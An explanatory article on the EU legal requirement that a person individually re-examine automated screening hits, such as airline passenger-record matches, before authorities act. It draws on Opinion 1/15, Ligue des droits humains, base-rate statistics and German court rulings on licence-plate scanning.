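# Human re-examination of automated screening results before adverse action

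## What the requirement says and where it applies

Human re-examination is a safeguard in European Union law that requires a person to check each positive result of automated screening individually before an authority takes any step that harms the individual concerned. In automated screening, governments use computers to check many people's airline bookings, phone records or internet traffic against databases or set criteria and select a few. A positive result that nobody has yet checked is called a hit, or a match in some laws.

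The standard wording of the rule comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion 1/15 of the Court* (2017), on a draft agreement for sending airline booking data to Canada. The Court reasoned that the screening results always carry some margin of error because they come from unverified data and models that officials set in advance. Any positive result must therefore undergo an individual re-examination "by non-automated means" before the authorities adopt a measure that adversely affects the passenger, such as refusal of entry, arrest or closer surveillance. On a plain reading, neither a second computer program nor an officer who approves fifty hits at once meets this requirement.

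### From booking to border

When someone books a flight from Toronto to Lisbon, the airline holds a passenger name record (PNR) that includes their itinerary, contact details and payment method. Most of these details are unremarkable on their own, but according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 84/17* (2017), together they can reveal a passenger's travel habits, relationships with other passengers, finances, diet or state of health.

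The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), or PNR Directive, governs the next steps. The airline sends the record to Portugal's passenger information unit between 24 and 48 hours before departure, and again once boarding has closed. Every participating country must set up such a unit within its police or security authorities. The airline only has to send data that it already collects for its own business. Nobody suspects Ms Ferreira of anything at this stage, since the airline sends every passenger's record.

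One of the two ways the unit can screen the record is to compare it with databases, such as those of wanted people or stolen passports. Suppose another Ana Ferreira is wanted for drug trafficking, and the computer reports a hit on this record. That is a false hit, meaning a hit on someone the screening was not meant to find.

The unit can also compare the record with what the directive calls "pre-determined criteria", which are rules or models that define which records produce a hit. This comparison doesn't look for a particular person, so it appeals to the police as a way to find people whom nobody suspected before. A rule might select one-way tickets that passengers bought in cash the day before departure. That example is invented because the authorities need not show a passenger the real criteria during the administrative procedure, as confirmed by the *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation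 of the PNR Directive* (2025) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU countries. The PNR Directive requires the criteria to be targeted, proportionate and specific, and they may never be based on race, religion, political opinion, health or sexual orientation, among other traits.

The human reviewer's task depends on which method produced the hit. After a database hit, the reviewer mostly has to decide whether the passenger is the person in the alert. After a hit from criteria, there is no one to compare the passenger with, so the reviewer has to ask whether anything about the passenger, besides fitting the pattern, gives grounds for suspicion.

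An officer at the unit in Lisbon then opens the record. Under Article 6(5) of the directive, this review is meant to verify whether the police or another competent authority needs to act. Passport-type details help if the airline has them. Ms Ferreira's date of birth is twenty years away from the wanted woman's, so the officer closes the case, and she enters the country without hearing of the match. The European Data Protection Board adds that the unit must not pass on a result when the review leaves nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime.

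If the dates of birth had matched, the unit could have sent her case to the police. The PNR Directive requires a human check before a hit leaves the unit, and Article 7(6) then prohibits the police from taking a decision that significantly affects someone solely because of the automated processing.

Under Opinion 1/15, the deadline for re-examination comes later, when the measure itself is adopted. Under the draft agreement, a Canadian computer would have analysed Ms Ferreira's booking before her flight home landed. A hit could have led to additional checks at the border, and those checks could have led to a binding decision about her. An hour of questioning in the arrivals hall could arguably be either an adverse measure or part of the re-examination. The question matters less under the EU's own system, because a person has to look at the hit before the police receive it.

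### Which data, which courts, which rights

The EU rules on airline bookings cover flights between the EU and the rest of the world, and their only purpose is to fight terrorism and serious crime. Governments may extend them to flights inside the EU, but the European Data Protection Board reads a 2022 Court of Justice judgment as allowing this only after an assessment finds a threat that can justify the extension.

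Phone and internet records raise the same problem on a larger scale. Traffic data are details of a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when and by what means. Location data show where a device is or was, for example from the phone mast it connected to. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about French and Belgian surveillance laws, the Court accepted that a state may have such data analysed automatically for all users, but only if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 123/20*, 2020). There too, a person must re-examine each hit before anyone acts on it.

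The Court of Justice has the last word on the meaning of EU law. Its two rulings have different legal effects because the cases reached it by different routes. Opinion 1/15 answered a request from the European Parliament about an agreement that was not yet in force. When such an opinion is adverse, the agreement may not enter into force unless the parties amend it or the EU changes its treaties. *La Quadrature du Net* began in national courts, which asked the Court how to interpret EU law. In that procedure the Court does not decide the dispute itself, but its answer binds the national court that asked and any other that faces a similar issue.

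The European Court of Human Rights, a non-EU court in Strasbourg, hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. It and the EU's Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, read each other's judgments. In Opinion 1/15, the Court of Justice cited a 2008 Strasbourg judgment, *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, when it held that safeguards are needed even more where a computer processes personal data.

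The Court of Justice in Luxembourg assesses screening against the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. Article 7 protects private and family life, home and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. Article 52(1) allows a limit on these rights if the law provides for it, it respects the essence of the right, and it is proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim, goes no further than necessary and is balanced against the harm it does. The Court derived the duty to re-examine hits from these provisions, so the duty can extend from screening one kind of record to screening another.

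### Re-examination, appeal and oversight

European law contains at least three separate duties that fit the phrase "human in the loop", though lawyers and officials often speak of it as a single thing. An authority can meet one of these duties while neglecting the others.

Re-examination falls on the authority. It covers every hit, it comes before the measure, and it happens whether or not anyone asks for it.

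A right to ask for human intervention after an automated decision works only if the person affected uses it. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, showed this problem in Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. A country could comply by giving people the opportunity to use the right, and if nobody used it, the automated decision could go ahead. Even a successful objection only obliged the organisation to critically review the criteria behind the decision, not to change them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which succeeded Article 15, also lets people ask for human intervention in some automated decisions.

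A right of this kind gives someone in Ms Ferreira's position little protection on its own. She cannot object to a hit that she does not know about, and human review comes too late if the police have already held her overnight. The right matters more once a case reaches a judge. According to the European Data Protection Board, the court must then be able to examine the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to do the same, except where state security is under threat.

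General human oversight covers the system as a whole, including whether the criteria discriminate, whether the databases are up to date and whether the program does what its designers intended. Opinion 1/15 required both re-examination and this kind of oversight, through a periodic joint review of the agreement that had to cover whether the models, criteria and databases were reliable and up to date. The PNR Directive provides for regular review of the criteria and a data protection officer with access to all the data that the unit processes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, also mainly concerns how a system is designed and run.

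Oversight and re-examination catch different mistakes. A well-audited system will still sometimes produce a false hit on Ms Ferreira, and an audit won't clear her while she is in the interview room. The officer who does clear her may not know that the same rule stops hundreds of people like her every month.

### From the French ban to the 2017 ruling

The idea that a computer should not decide alone about a person is almost as old as data protection law, though the first statutes did not contain it. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) notes that neither the data protection act of the German state of Hesse nor the German federal act dealt with automated decisions. France was the first to restrict them, after the press revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's records on every citizen through a single identifier. The government's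 1976 bill banned fully automated decisions by courts and public administrations, and parliament extended the ban to private bodies.

The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), set a stricter rule for court decisions than for others, a distinction that later laws mostly dropped. An administrative or private decision that assessed human behaviour could not have an automated profile as its *sole* basis. The rule for court decisions omitted the word "sole", so a judge could not rely on such a profile even in part. Article 3 also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone invoked the results against them.

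French legislators were mostly worried about the future. They had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States, and they feared what their parliamentary report called a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer" (Djeffal's translation). They also admitted that human decisions could be wrong. Few countries copied them. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, did not cover the subject.

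The 1995 directive brought the rule to the whole EU in a softened form. The European Commission had first proposed a general prohibition, which became a right with exceptions by the end of the negotiations. While drafting it, the Commission warned that officials might rely too heavily on a computer's output because it looks "objective and incontrovertible" (quoted by Bygrave), and give up their own responsibility. Researchers now use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. Article 15 did not quite address that concern, because it covered decisions based *solely* on automated processing, whereas the Commission was describing a human who is present and defers to the computer. It also applied only where the processing served to evaluate aspects of someone's personality or conduct, which a bare match between a name and a list of wanted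 people hardly does.

On 27 April 2016 the EU adopted the GDPR, which Privacy Laws & Business (2025) describes as expanding the protection of people subject to automated decisions, and the PNR Directive, which expressly requires individual review of every positive match. The draft agreement with Canada, signed two years earlier, had no such requirement. Its Article 15 repeated the older formula that Canada would take no significantly adverse decision "solely on the basis of automated processing". In Opinion 1/15 the Court interpreted this prohibition as requiring a person to examine every hit, whether it came from a database or a model, before the measure was taken.

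## How automated screening produces wrong hits

At the hearing on Opinion 1/15, the French government and the European Commission, which had negotiated the draft agreement with Canada, conceded that the screening would make some mistakes. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) added that the margin of error "appears to be significant", but gave no figure. It took this view from a 2008 opinion by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that monitors privacy in the EU's institutions. The size of the problem depends partly on how often the computer is wrong about a passenger and partly on how rare its targets are.

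### Where the errors come from

Passengers and travel agents supply most booking data, and airlines use it to sell and manage seats, so it may not have been checked against a passport. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), part of its review of the PNR Directive, lists typical faults: misspelt names, an email address in the payment field, a "Mr" attached to the surname. Most of these would not stop a person from understanding a record, but they can make it unreadable to the unit's software. Airlines have no duty to make sure that the data they send is complete, accurate or up to date.

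Many records also contain little information about the passenger. Travel agencies and tour operators make up to half of all flight reservations in some countries, and they usually give the airline little more than the passenger's name because they fear it will use contact details to poach their customers. Some airlines charge passengers for booking mistakes, which national authorities told the Commission makes the data much more reliable. Errors such as misspellings can make an innocent passenger's name match a wanted person's, or prevent a wanted person from being matched.

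Ms Ferreira's false hit had a different cause. She was confused with another person who had the same name. Her flight came from outside the EU, and governments can require airlines to collect passport details on such flights, including the date of birth. Airlines usually have no such duty on a flight from Paris to Lisbon, so the officer might have only a common name and an itinerary. One country told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because it lacked the details to confirm them, though some may have been right.

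With a date of birth, the software could have ruled out the wrong Ana Ferreira before any officer saw her record. Two newer EU regulations, 2025/12 and 2025/13, will require airlines to send passport-type data through a central router. The router was not yet operating as of June 2026, according to the German federal government's reply to parliamentary questions, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

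A hit can also identify the right person and still be wrong. A court may have withdrawn the warrant without anyone deleting the alert, or the alert may be valid but unrelated to terrorism or serious crime. The Commission found the second problem in comparisons with the Schengen Information System (SIS), the EU's shared database of alerts on people and objects. The SIS includes people wanted under a European Arrest Warrant, which a judge can issue for an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. The PNR Directive covers only listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Many alerts don't describe the offence in enough detail for an officer to tell quickly whether the Directive covers it.

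Some countries don't compare bookings with the SIS. Others use only certain types of alert, which reduces irrelevant hits but may also lose relevant ones. A third group compares bookings with all alerts and leaves reviewers to sort the hits. That takes a lot of staff time and puts officers in an awkward position, because they usually have a duty to act on any offence they come across. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, a comment by the digital rights network EDRi, also objects that police databases reflect discriminatory policing, so some people are more likely to be in them for reasons unrelated to their conduct. A reviewer won't find that error by confirming that the passenger is the person in the alert.

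Criteria produce false hits even when all the data is correct, because they describe behaviour that is more common among smugglers than among other passengers but not unique to smugglers. National authorities told the Commission that they look for, for example, a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay, or a booking through an agency that traffickers are known to use. But someone might take the longer route to see a relative on the way, and honest customers use the same travel agency.

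Screening criteria also go out of date, because units build many of them from past cases and smugglers change their routes. One country wrote criteria after arresting several drug smugglers and later caught a passenger with 4 kg of heroin whom the police had not known about. The same criteria could keep flagging travellers on the old route long after the smugglers had moved elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

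Three numbers determine what share of hits is correct. The base rate, *b*, is the share of screened people who really are targets. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of targets who produce a hit. The false-hit rate, *f*, is the share of everyone else who produce one. Then:

$$\text{share of hits that are correct} = \frac{b \times d}{b \times d + (1-b) \times f}$$

The probability that a hit is correct is the share of all passengers who are targets and produce a hit, divided by the share of all passengers who produce a hit, rightly or wrongly. A false-hit rate of 0.1% means that one in 1,000 innocent passengers produces a hit, but it is easy to misread as meaning that a hit is 99.9% certain. When there are millions of innocent passengers, this rate produces thousands of false hits.

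The Canadian case provides numbers for an example. According to information from Canada's border agency that the Commission passed on to the Court, processing booking data had helped lead to the arrest of 178 of the 28 million people who flew between the EU and Canada from April 2014 to March 2015. The example assumes that these 178 people were the only targets, although the figure leaves out anyone the screening missed and an arrest doesn't prove guilt. The error rates in the example are also assumptions.

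The base rate is then about one in 157,000. If the computer detects 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other passengers, it produces about 160 true hits and 28,000 false ones. Only about one hit in 176 is correct. An office handling all of them would receive about 540 hits a week, of which three would be correct.

If a reviewer then clears 95% of the false hits and keeps 90% of the true ones, about 1,400 false hits and 144 true ones remain. The share of hits that are correct rises sixteenfold, to about 9%, but ten out of eleven people whom the reviewer passes on are still innocent. Of the 178 targets, the computer missed 18 and the reviewer wrongly cleared another 16, a total of 34.

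The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before screening, the odds against a given passenger being a target are about 157,000 to 1. A target is 900 times as likely as anyone else to produce a hit (90% divided by 0.1%), so a hit shortens the odds to about 175 to 1 against. The reviewer is 18 times as likely to keep a true hit as a false one (90% divided by 5%), which shortens them to about 10 to 1 against. Most of the hits the reviewer keeps are still wrong because targets are so rare, even though the computer and the reviewer are both accurate in this example.

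The results react very differently to each assumption:

| Change to the example | True hits | False hits | Correct before review | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 28,000 | 0.6% | 9% |
| Computer detects every target | 178 | 28,000 | 0.6% | 10% |
| Computer detects half the targets | 89 | 28,000 | 0.3% | 5% |
| False-hit rate of 1% | 160 | 280,000 | 0.06% | 1% |
| False-hit rate of 0.01% | 160 | 2,800 | 5% | 51% |
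| Ten times as many targets | 1,602 | 28,000 | 5% | 51% |
| Reviewer clears 80% of false hits | 160 | 28,000 | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Reviewer clears 99% of false hits | 160 | 28,000 | 0.6% | 34% |
| Reviewer keeps only half the true hits | 160 | 28,000 | 0.6% | 5% |

Perfect detection would catch the 18 targets who otherwise get through, but it hardly changes the share of hits that are correct. The false-hit rate affects that share far more, and cutting it tenfold has the same effect on the percentages as a tenfold increase in targets. The reviewer's skill at clearing innocent people also has a large effect. If the reviewer clears 80% of the false hits instead of 95%, 5,600 innocent passengers remain under suspicion instead of 1,400.

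The example treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed, but in practice they depend on the information available. An officer who sees only the name that the computer has already matched can do little to check the match, whereas a date of birth or a photograph may show immediately whether it is correct.

### What the published figures count

According to the Commission's 2020 review, automated processing across the EU in 2019 produced hits for 0.59% of all passengers whose data the units had collected. After individual review, the units referred 0.11% of passengers to the police or other competent authorities. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%.

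The CJEU (2022) used these figures in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about the PNR Directive referred by a Belgian court, to conclude that at least five out of six people identified by the screening in 2018 and 2019 were false hits. The Commission's percentages imply 84% for 2018, which fits, but about 81% for 2019, which is slightly less than five in six. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes every hit a unit did not forward was incorrect.

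The five-in-six figure is best read as the share of hits that units dropped after review, and some of those hits were correct. A unit drops a hit if the alert concerns a minor offence, even when the hit identifies the right person, and it may drop one because it has no date of birth to confirm the match. Hits sent to the police may also be wrong, and the police often don't tell the unit what came of a case. The Commission warned that countries had not compiled their statistics in a standard way and that the numbers could not support "hard quantitative analysis".

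EDRi regards the figure as ample evidence that the screening is unsuitable for preventing terrorism and serious crime, but the ratio alone can't prove that, because even a careful system produces mostly false hits when targets are very rare. In the Canadian example, 99.4% of hits are wrong before review. The value of screening also depends on whom it finds, what happens to the people it wrongly selects, and whether the review catches the mistakes. The Court acknowledged the high number of false hits but accepted the system, relying heavily on that review.

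Germany has published more recent and more detailed numbers. The federal government's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union* gives those for 2023, and its *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) gives those for 2024. The passenger totals count frequent flyers more than once.

| Year | Passengers | Before review | Forwarded after review | Arrests |
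|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 125.7 million | 383,778 hits | 68,856 cases | 1,484 |
| 2024 | 153.7 million | 214,240 cases | 89,982 cases | 1,525 |
| 2025 | 176.9 million | 247,042 cases | 100,406 cases | 1,556 |

The government changed how it counted hits after 2023, so the share that survived review (the fourth column divided by the third) can't be compared between 2023 and later years. One passenger on one flight can set off several hits. The 2023 figure counts each of them, while the later figures combine them into a single case. The share was 18% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 41% in 2025, and only the last two are comparable. The EU-wide percentages may have the same problem, given how differently countries kept their statistics.

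Rates can also be wrong because they use the wrong denominator. In the introduction to their questions about 2023, members of parliament from the party Die Linke calculated that police had met wanted people among only 0.005% of passengers in 2022. They had divided by 424 million records, but airlines send several records for each passenger (about 3.6 on average in 2023), so the true share was probably three or four times higher.

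Most of the cases that the German unit forwards come from alerts on objects rather than wanted people. There were 76,204 of these referrals in 2025, and the government has not evaluated their outcomes. For alerts on people, the government counts the cases in which officers confirmed that the passenger they met was the person in the alert. There were 12,819 such cases in 2025, including 5,408 open checks, 2,549 covert checks or police observations, 1,556 arrests and 458 refusals of entry.

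If the object alerts and the total are counted in the same unit, about 24,000 other cases went to the police, who found and identified the right person in slightly more than half of them. The government did not explain the remaining cases. Some of those passengers may have booked but never flown, a problem Die Linke raised in its questions.

Whether a hit counts as correct therefore depends on the target. About 41% of the German cases passed the unit's review in 2025, but only 0.6% ended in an arrest. The second figure matches the one in the Canadian example by coincidence, but it measures something else, since most alerts are not requests for an arrest. The German figures also suggest that the example's assumed false-hit rate of 0.1% is reasonable, because the cases that the unit did not forward amounted to about 0.08% of passengers. The equivalent EU figure for 2019 was 0.48%. Both figures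 include some hits that were not really false.

The German statistics include very little about screening by criteria, which the government calls patterns. Pattern hits accounted for only 4,615 of the 247,042 cases in 2025, or about 2%. An error rate matters most for this method because it selects people nobody was looking for, but the government did not report how many pattern hits were upheld on review. Germany had 56 active patterns in May 2024 and 83 in October 2025, yet the number of pattern cases fell by a third between 2024 and 2025, possibly because the newer patterns are narrower.

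None of the German or EU figures counts missed targets. Counting them would require knowing which wanted people had flown without producing a hit, and the authorities mostly learn of such people by accident, if at all. The *Ligue des droits humains* judgment mentions the possibility of false negatives without giving a number. There are good reasons to expect some. The Commission reported that criminals break up their journeys and continue by train or ferry to hide where they are going. The German system covered about 91% of air passengers in 2026. It does not cover private flights, and the government has no information about their passengers. An officer reviewing hits can also miss a target by discarding a correct match that the data cannot confirm.

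### Why better models still produce mostly false hits

A better model could cut the false-hit rate by a factor of ten. In the Canadian example, this would spare about 25,000 people a year from being flagged and save officers from having to check their records, but about 95% of the remaining hits would still be false. For half the hits to be right before review, the computer could flag no more than one in 175,000 innocent passengers.

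Much of the remaining error has causes outside the model. No program can use a date of birth that the airline never collected. If a smuggler and a tourist have made identical bookings, the program must either flag both or pass both. Officials can tighten the criteria to flag fewer people, but they will miss more targets. If stricter criteria cut the false-hit rate to 0.01% and also halved the detection rate to 45%, the share of hits that are correct would rise from 0.6% to 2.8%, but the program would miss 98 of the 178 targets.

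Another option is to raise the base rate. If officials could identify routes that carried all the targets and only a tenth of the passengers, 5% of hits would be correct with the same model. Germany has instead broadened its screening as more airlines joined the system. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of screened passengers rose by 41% but arrests rose by only 5%, so arrests per million passengers fell from 11.8 to 8.8. Other things may have changed over those two years, but the figures are consistent with the extra passengers including few extra targets.

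Models also need examples to learn from, and few of the many millions of travellers are confirmed targets. The Commission argued in 2020 that units had to keep everyone's data for five years, partly to learn what normal travel looks like and avoid false hits. Since the 2022 judgment restricted storage, Germany has automatically deleted most records after six months, including 586 million in 2025. This protects the passengers whose records are deleted but leaves less data for testing new criteria.

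The police could supply some of the missing information by telling the units which hits turned out to be right. Many don't, often because an investigation is secret or still under way. In one country the authorities refused because reporting back on individual cases would count as processing personal data, and they could find no legal basis for it.

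## Why courts require re-examination: the proportionality reasoning

When the Court of Justice of the European Union examined the draft agreement with Canada, even the agreement's defenders accepted that the screening would flag some innocent passengers. The Court used those errors to decide which safeguards the agreement needed, including re-examination, rather than as a reason to forbid the screening. Its reasoning follows the proportionality test in Article 52(1) of the Charter, which a court applies after finding that a measure interferes with a right.

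### Opinion 1/15, step by step

Under the Court's settled case law, passing personal data to a public authority is an interference, whatever the authority later does with it. This holds even if the data is not sensitive and the passenger suffers no inconvenience. The agreement therefore affected everyone who flew between the EU and Canada, including the vast majority who would never produce a hit.

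The interference was more serious because Canada would continuously receive data on all passengers, could keep it for up to five years, and would analyse it without any reason to suspect them. The analysis could also produce new information about their private lives.

If the airline has already interfered with Ms Ferreira's rights by sending her booking, an officer who clears her the next day can't undo the interference. Re-examination can only help to justify it in law, by keeping it from going further than necessary.

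The Court quickly found that the next few conditions were met. The screening needed its own legal basis because passengers had given their data to the airlines to book a flight, not for police work. The agreement could serve as that basis, since the European Parliament has to approve such a treaty much as it does an EU law. The agreement left the essence of the right to private life intact because booking data reveals only certain aspects of a person's life, mainly air travel. The fight against terrorism and serious transnational crime was important enough to justify even serious interferences.

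The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with suitability in two paragraphs. It relied on a Commission document stating that the analysis speeds up border checks, and on the 178 arrests that Canada's border agency had reported. It did not ask how many of the people arrested would have been caught by the police anyway, and it did not consider false hits at this stage.

Most of the judges' reasoning came under the next heading, strict necessity. Under the test in paragraphs 140 and 141, exceptions to data protection may go only as far as is strictly necessary, so the law that creates them must have clear and precise rules on its scope, along with minimum safeguards against abuse. The judges therefore asked whether the agreement had rules that would keep the errors of Canada's screening in check, rather than whether the screening was accurate enough.

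The test can be demanding. The Court objected to the "etc." in the agreement's heading on frequent-flyer information, and to a free-text heading for "general remarks", because neither limited what airlines could send. It also held that Canada could not keep every passenger's data after they had left the country, because those who had passed all the checks no longer had even an indirect connection with the fight against crime.

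But the Court accepted that Canada could screen every passenger. The screening was meant to find people the authorities did not yet know, and offenders could get around it if Canada exempted certain groups or places of origin. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, everyone who enters a country by air must also comply with its entry rules, and the Court regarded the screening as part of border control. The screening would therefore still cover every innocent passenger.

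### From a margin of error to three safeguards

The Court began its reasoning on automated processing (paragraphs 168 to 174) with the margin of error that comes with unverified data and preset models. It held that the analyses "necessarily" have such a margin, so its argument does not depend on how good Canada's software was.

The Court had much less evidence when it called the margin of error significant. It cited a 2008 opinion that was nine years old and concerned a proposed EU screening scheme, not the Canadian one.

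Because the data supplied by passengers was unreliable, the Court set requirements for the parts of the system that officials controlled. It held that how far the analyses intrude on passengers' rights "essentially depends on" the models, criteria and databases. The models and criteria therefore had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, so that they would single out people who might be under "reasonable suspicion" of terrorism or serious transnational crime. The databases had to be reliable, up to date and limited to those that Canada used against such crimes. A person had to re-examine every hit before anyone acted on it. The periodic joint review of the agreement had to cover the models and databases, taking account of statistics and international research.

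When targets are rare, it is hard to meet the standard of reasonable suspicion with an automated hit alone. In the example based on the Canadian figures, only one hit in 176 was correct before review, even assuming a fairly accurate computer. Few people would call a passenger a reasonable suspect on those odds. Good criteria can improve the odds, but most of the grounds for suspicion have to come from what the officer finds in the re-examination, if anything.

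The Court of Justice of the European Union read a duty to re-examine each hit into Article 15 of the draft agreement, which barred only significantly harmful decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, the article would arguably have been satisfied if an officer signed off the computer's result, because the decision would no longer have been solely automated. The Court also left out the word "significantly" when it stated the duty, which suggests that even a minor adverse measure requires a check.

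The court's only reason for requiring re-examination was the margin of error. It did not cite Article 6(5) of the PNR Directive, the EU's own rule on individual review, although it had cited other articles of that directive, on sensitive data, a few paragraphs earlier. It also offered no evidence that a person would catch the computer's mistakes. That assumption is easier to accept for database hits than for hits based on criteria.

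Re-examination is also weaker than the prior approval that the Court required elsewhere in the same opinion, because a colleague from the same agency can carry it out. Canadian officials who wanted to use a passenger's booking data during the passenger's stay would first need approval from a court or an independent administrative body, except in urgent cases. The Court did not require this for screening at the border, because it held that such checks by their nature cannot depend on prior approval. Re-examination in effect takes the place of that approval.

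The Court found the draft agreement incompatible with the Charter. It listed specific and reliable criteria among the necessary changes, but not re-examination, because it read Article 15 as already requiring this. The text of Article 15 would therefore still have contained only the original ban on purely automated decisions.

### Suitability when most hits are wrong

The Court discussed errors in the abstract in Opinion 1/15, but it had figures in front of it in *Ligue des droits humains*, the Belgian case on the PNR Directive brought by the human rights organisation of that name. Thomas von Danwitz was the rapporteur in both cases, the judge who prepares a case for the others.

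Thönnes (2021), a legal researcher who attended the hearing that July, reports that Judge von Danwitz questioned the European Commission at length about false hits. The judge put their share at more than 81% and doubted that anyone would welcome a PCR test with "a sensitivity of 19%". This misuses the term "sensitivity", which is the share of real cases that a test detects and was unknown for the screening. The 19% was the share of hits that the units had forwarded after review. But the judge also identified the underlying cause of the false hits, which was that the targets were rare. The Commission replied that "the legislator is not required to conduct mathematical demonstrations".

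Eleven delegations from member states and EU institutions defended the directive, but Thönnes found their evidence of its usefulness purely anecdotal. France described the arrest of a man who ran a prostitution ring and was on his way to Bangkok with several minors. Poland mentioned cigarette smuggling. It remained unclear how many such cases the police could have detected by older methods.

Thönnes also reports figures from a German court case. The federal criminal police had screened 31.6 million passenger records against databases and obtained 237,643 hits. Officers reviewed the hits and removed 99.6% of them, leaving 910, but in 396 of those cases (44%) the passenger turned out not to be the wanted person.

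In its June 2022 judgment, the CJEU began from the principle that judges should, as far as possible, interpret an EU law in a way that keeps it valid. It nevertheless called the interference with passengers' rights "undeniably serious" and described the screening as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance.

The court considers the false hits twice in the judgment, with opposite effects. It first treats them as part of what makes the interference serious, because each hit leads to a careful analysis of the passenger's data. On this view, re-examination is itself an intrusion. To clear Ms Ferreira, an officer has to read her booking, which nobody would have done if the computer had not flagged her.

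The CJEU also considered errors when it assessed suitability. It accepted that false hits and missed targets could limit the system's suitability, but they could not make it unsuitable, because the screening had already identified some passengers who presented a risk. Given the number of false hits, the court found that suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check that follows. This gave re-examination a more central role than in Opinion 1/15, where it had been one safeguard among several.

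A suitability test of this kind is very hard to fail. If two systems each find the same 100 smugglers, one with 500 false hits and the other with 5 million, both are suitable because both contribute to the fight against crime. The difference in false hits can only count when a court balances harm against benefit.

The CJEU said that the seriousness of the interference must be proportionate to the importance of the aim. But fighting terrorism is equally important whether a system catches one terrorist a year or a thousand. If a court weighs the interference against the aim without considering results, it can still approve a system that performs very poorly.

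The judgment was much stricter about flights within the EU. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a country may screen these flights only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. This restriction reduces the number of false hits, but each remaining hit is no more likely to be correct unless the base rate rises.

### The missing threshold

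In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), Thönnes and the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula object that the Court treated false hits as a possible obstacle to proportionality without saying how many would be too many. They add that the judgment omits the base-rate problem, which had come up at the hearing. They doubt that procedural safeguards can make the screening suitable as long as that problem remains, and they question whether officials who face thousands of false matches can engage meaningfully with each one.

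Other critics wanted the Court to strike the directive down. EDRi thought the false hits were reason enough. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* argues that the judges saved the directive by adding limits that are not in its text, such as a duty to notify passengers, and that they still left an instrument of indiscriminate surveillance in place.

The judgment sets no threshold for the share of false hits, as Thönnes and Vavoula point out, but a sensible one would be difficult to set. Authorities can change that share by counting differently, as the German figures show. A fixed limit would also treat a hit that takes up five minutes of an officer's time the same as one that puts a passenger in a cell overnight. And it would most affect systems that look for the rarest crimes, some of which are the most serious.

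A better metric might be how many innocent people suffer adverse action for each offender found. It would count the harm that remains after re-examination, so it would reflect careless reviews. Courts could then compare one system with another, or the same system before and after a change in its criteria. However, nobody can calculate the number reliably because feedback from the police is lacking.

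The same gap makes it hard to apply the condition that the CJEU did set, because a court can't judge whether the screening is suitable without knowing whether the human check works properly. If evidence emerged that reviewers in one country approved almost every hit, a court there would have good grounds to ask the CJEU to look at the directive again.

### German courts and the misread number plate

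Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) has ruled on a simpler form of screening, in which the police photograph passing cars, software reads the number plates, and a computer compares them with lists of wanted vehicles. The right at stake is informational self-determination, which protects people against the unlimited collection and use of their personal data.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatisierte Erfassung von Kraftfahrzeugkennzeichen* (2008) concerned licence-plate scanning laws in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein. In Hesse, the system took about a second to compare a plate with some 2.7 million plates from German and European databases. If there was no match, the device erased the plate automatically. If there was a match, the operator compared the photograph with the characters the software had read, then checked whether the alert was still current and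 what it was for. Data that failed the check had to be deleted immediately.

The judges held that the scan did not interfere with a driver's rights if it produced no hit and the law and the technology ensured that the data was deleted immediately and without trace. An interference began when the system stored a plate and made it available to the police. Automatic deletion, rather than the operator's check, therefore protected most drivers. The check also did not help to justify the interference with the others. The Bundesverfassungsgericht declared both laws void because they did not define the purpose of the scanning clearly enough and let the police scan without any particular reason.

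A later case from Bavaria raised the question of misread plates. According to FIfF, an association of German computing professionals, the Bavarian devices checked 8 to 10 million drivers a month and reported a listed vehicle 40,000 to 50,000 times, but only 500 to 900 of these reports were real hits. The rest, about 98%, were reading errors. An officer looked at each image and deleted the record if the software had misread the plate.

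A driver with homes in Bavaria and Austria went to court to stop the police from scanning his number plate. The Federal Administrative Court rejected his case in 2014. It reasoned that an officer who looks at a misread plate is only making up for the machine's imperfections and deletes the data immediately, so the driver's rights are not affected. If that were correct, human checking would eliminate the interference with people who produce a false hit rather than just reduce it.

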